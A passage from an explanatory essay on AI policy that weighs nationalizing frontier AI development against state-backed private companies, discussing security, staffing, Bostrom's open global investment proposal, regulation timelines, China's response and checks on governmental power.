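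The effect of merging on speed also changes over time. Pooling chips might put a project 12 months ahead, but only once, while bureaucracy would slow it down every year. If the merged project worked 25 percent more slowly, it would lose three months of progress a year and use up the 12-month gain in four years. Merging would therefore suit a short, urgent effort better than a long one.

Staffing is another problem. Schneier and Sanders would set salaries at civil service levels and let dissatisfied employees leave. Losing staff this way would be a serious risk if private or foreign developers still paid far more. A government could avoid it by letting contractors employ the researchers, as they did at Los Alamos. But the researchers would still need security clearances, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a large share of the best ones would have to be Chinese nationals.

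### Where the Manhattan Project comparison holds and fails

Governments usually keep a military lead by protecting the last few steps of production, without taking over whole industries. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, but private companies make most of these, and the government is often not the biggest customer. A rival with plenty of electricity still can't build a stealth bomber without the right engineers and blueprints. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state oversees so much of the supply chain. If AI is more like electricity than nuclear weapons, the military can buy ordinary models, add its own secret data and software, and keep only the resulting system secret.

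This argument was stronger in 2024, when GPT-4 could solve only about 2 percent of a set of real programming problems by itself, but 14 to 23 percent with special software built around it. Much of a model's usefulness came from that added software, which a government could have kept to itself. General models have since become far more capable. Anthropic built Mythos as a general model, and officials say it identified vulnerabilities in classified systems within hours. If the model itself is dangerous, protecting only what the military adds to it isn't enough. That is a good reason to secure the model, but not necessarily to nationalize its maker, since governments already license private companies to make other dangerous products, such as explosives.

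AI differs most clearly from nuclear weapons in who uses it. A nuclear weapon does damage when a leader orders an attack. Gibbons points out that AI does harm when people misuse a model after a company releases it, and that nuclear weapons have no equivalent release. Rules about who can launch a missile therefore offer little guidance on selling a model to hundreds of millions of people.

The two technologies also have different origins. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze says the truly new thing about AI is that it came out of the private sector, from the technology and business of search engines and advertising. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he also thinks it is falsely comforting to compare AI to the nuclear arms race, because people who do so already know that the world survived that race.

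The comparison holds better for security and scarce materials. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the Army support and guard AI research as it did the work on the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to uranium because both are physical goods that governments can track and withhold. But in both respects, the history supports state backing as much as state control.

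### The case for companies with state backing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a model called open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. Bostrom thinks the present system already roughly resembles this model, so the main task may be to resist proposals to move away from it, such as nationalization.

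In one version, a single American corporation buys up its competitors, and the government agrees not to enforce antitrust law. Any one country, even a rival, could own a stake up to a limit such as 20 percent. Anyone could buy shares that pay profits, but shares with more votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The American government could still vet technical staff and block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalize the company or tax away its profits. The company would place data centers in several countries to make that promise harder to break.

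Bostrom mainly argues that powerful people who own shares in the project would want to preserve that arrangement, and that a rival government with some influence and an expected share of the profits would have less reason to start a dangerous race. He adds that courts and investors already know how to protect property, while a new institution for governing AGI might fail under pressure.

Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer to the world as a whole. He compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 (everyone has the same) to nearly 1 (one person has everything). Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so if they shared a national project equally and nobody else got anything, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

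This comparison assumes that a national project shares nothing with foreigners, although Aschenbrenner wants to offer its peaceful benefits to other countries. The result reverses within the United States, where an equal public stake would be much fairer than Bostrom's model because the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of publicly traded shares.

Open ownership also conflicts with strict security. Research secrecy at ISL5 requires clearances from a single country, while Bostrom wants foreign shareholders and data centers abroad. Nonvoting shares and strict limits on what investors can learn would reduce the security risk, but a rival with no influence or information would have less reason to cooperate. The government also can't easily bind itself, because a later Congress can repeal a promise not to nationalize. Even a government that keeps the promise can shut off a company's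 models, as it did in June. That interruption lasted 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

Any form of state backing lets private owners profit from public protection. If taxpayers spend tens of billions of dollars on secure data centers and counter-espionage, much of the benefit may go to shareholders. The government can recover some of the money through rent, fees or taxes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates.

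Keeping officials independent of the companies is harder. Officials need the companies' models, and often their expertise, to judge whether those models are safe. After the June order, Anthropic promised staff and computing power for government testing, so the government now relies partly on Anthropic's own resources to check Anthropic's work. A military that used one company's models everywhere would also hesitate to shut them off. Having several developers helps because officials can turn to a competitor, which they could not do under Bostrom's single corporation.

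### What would change each side's mind

Some designs fall between the two positions. Forethought suggests a central project limited to basic training and safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep training models but need a central body's approval before building a much more capable one. The first design needs strong limits on the central project, and the second needs a regulator that can refuse approval.

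The disagreement about security is whether a government can protect several companies as well as it could protect one project. Having NSA hackers repeatedly attack both the companies and a government-run site would provide good evidence. If the companies still failed after the government had given them intelligence, vetting and time to fix their weaknesses, while the government-run site kept the hackers out, Forethought would have reason to reconsider. If the companies kept them out equally well, Aschenbrenner's claim that security alone requires a government project would be wrong.

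The sides also disagree about how much time regulators will have. Regulation might work if AI improves steadily over many years, but not if years of progress happen within months. Evidence that AI was rapidly taking over AI research would therefore strengthen the case for a government-run project. Opponents of such a project could change their minds if a regulator repeatedly failed to delay dangerous training runs, and supporters could change theirs if a regulator succeeded without ruining the companies.

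The case for a national project also depends on how China would respond. A merger would be more attractive if China couldn't speed up much, and Huawei's shortage of chips suggests that it might not be able to. But a China that couldn't catch up might be more tempted by sabotage. The case would be weaker if Beijing responded to a national project by merging its own developers or attacking American data centers. But if Beijing was already preparing to do either while American AI remained private, avoiding a national project would provide less safety than opponents of one hope.

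The hardest disagreement to settle is about power. Aschenbrenner wants a government project "regardless of the Administration", while some of Schneier's readers wouldn't trust any government with one. Opponents would have more reason to accept a project if Congress first created a board that could stop it, and that board then overruled a president. Supporters would have reason to reconsider if officials used their existing powers over AI companies to punish critics or help political allies. Even a board that worked well in ordinary times might fail once the people it was meant to restrain controlled a superintelligence, and nobody can test that in advance.
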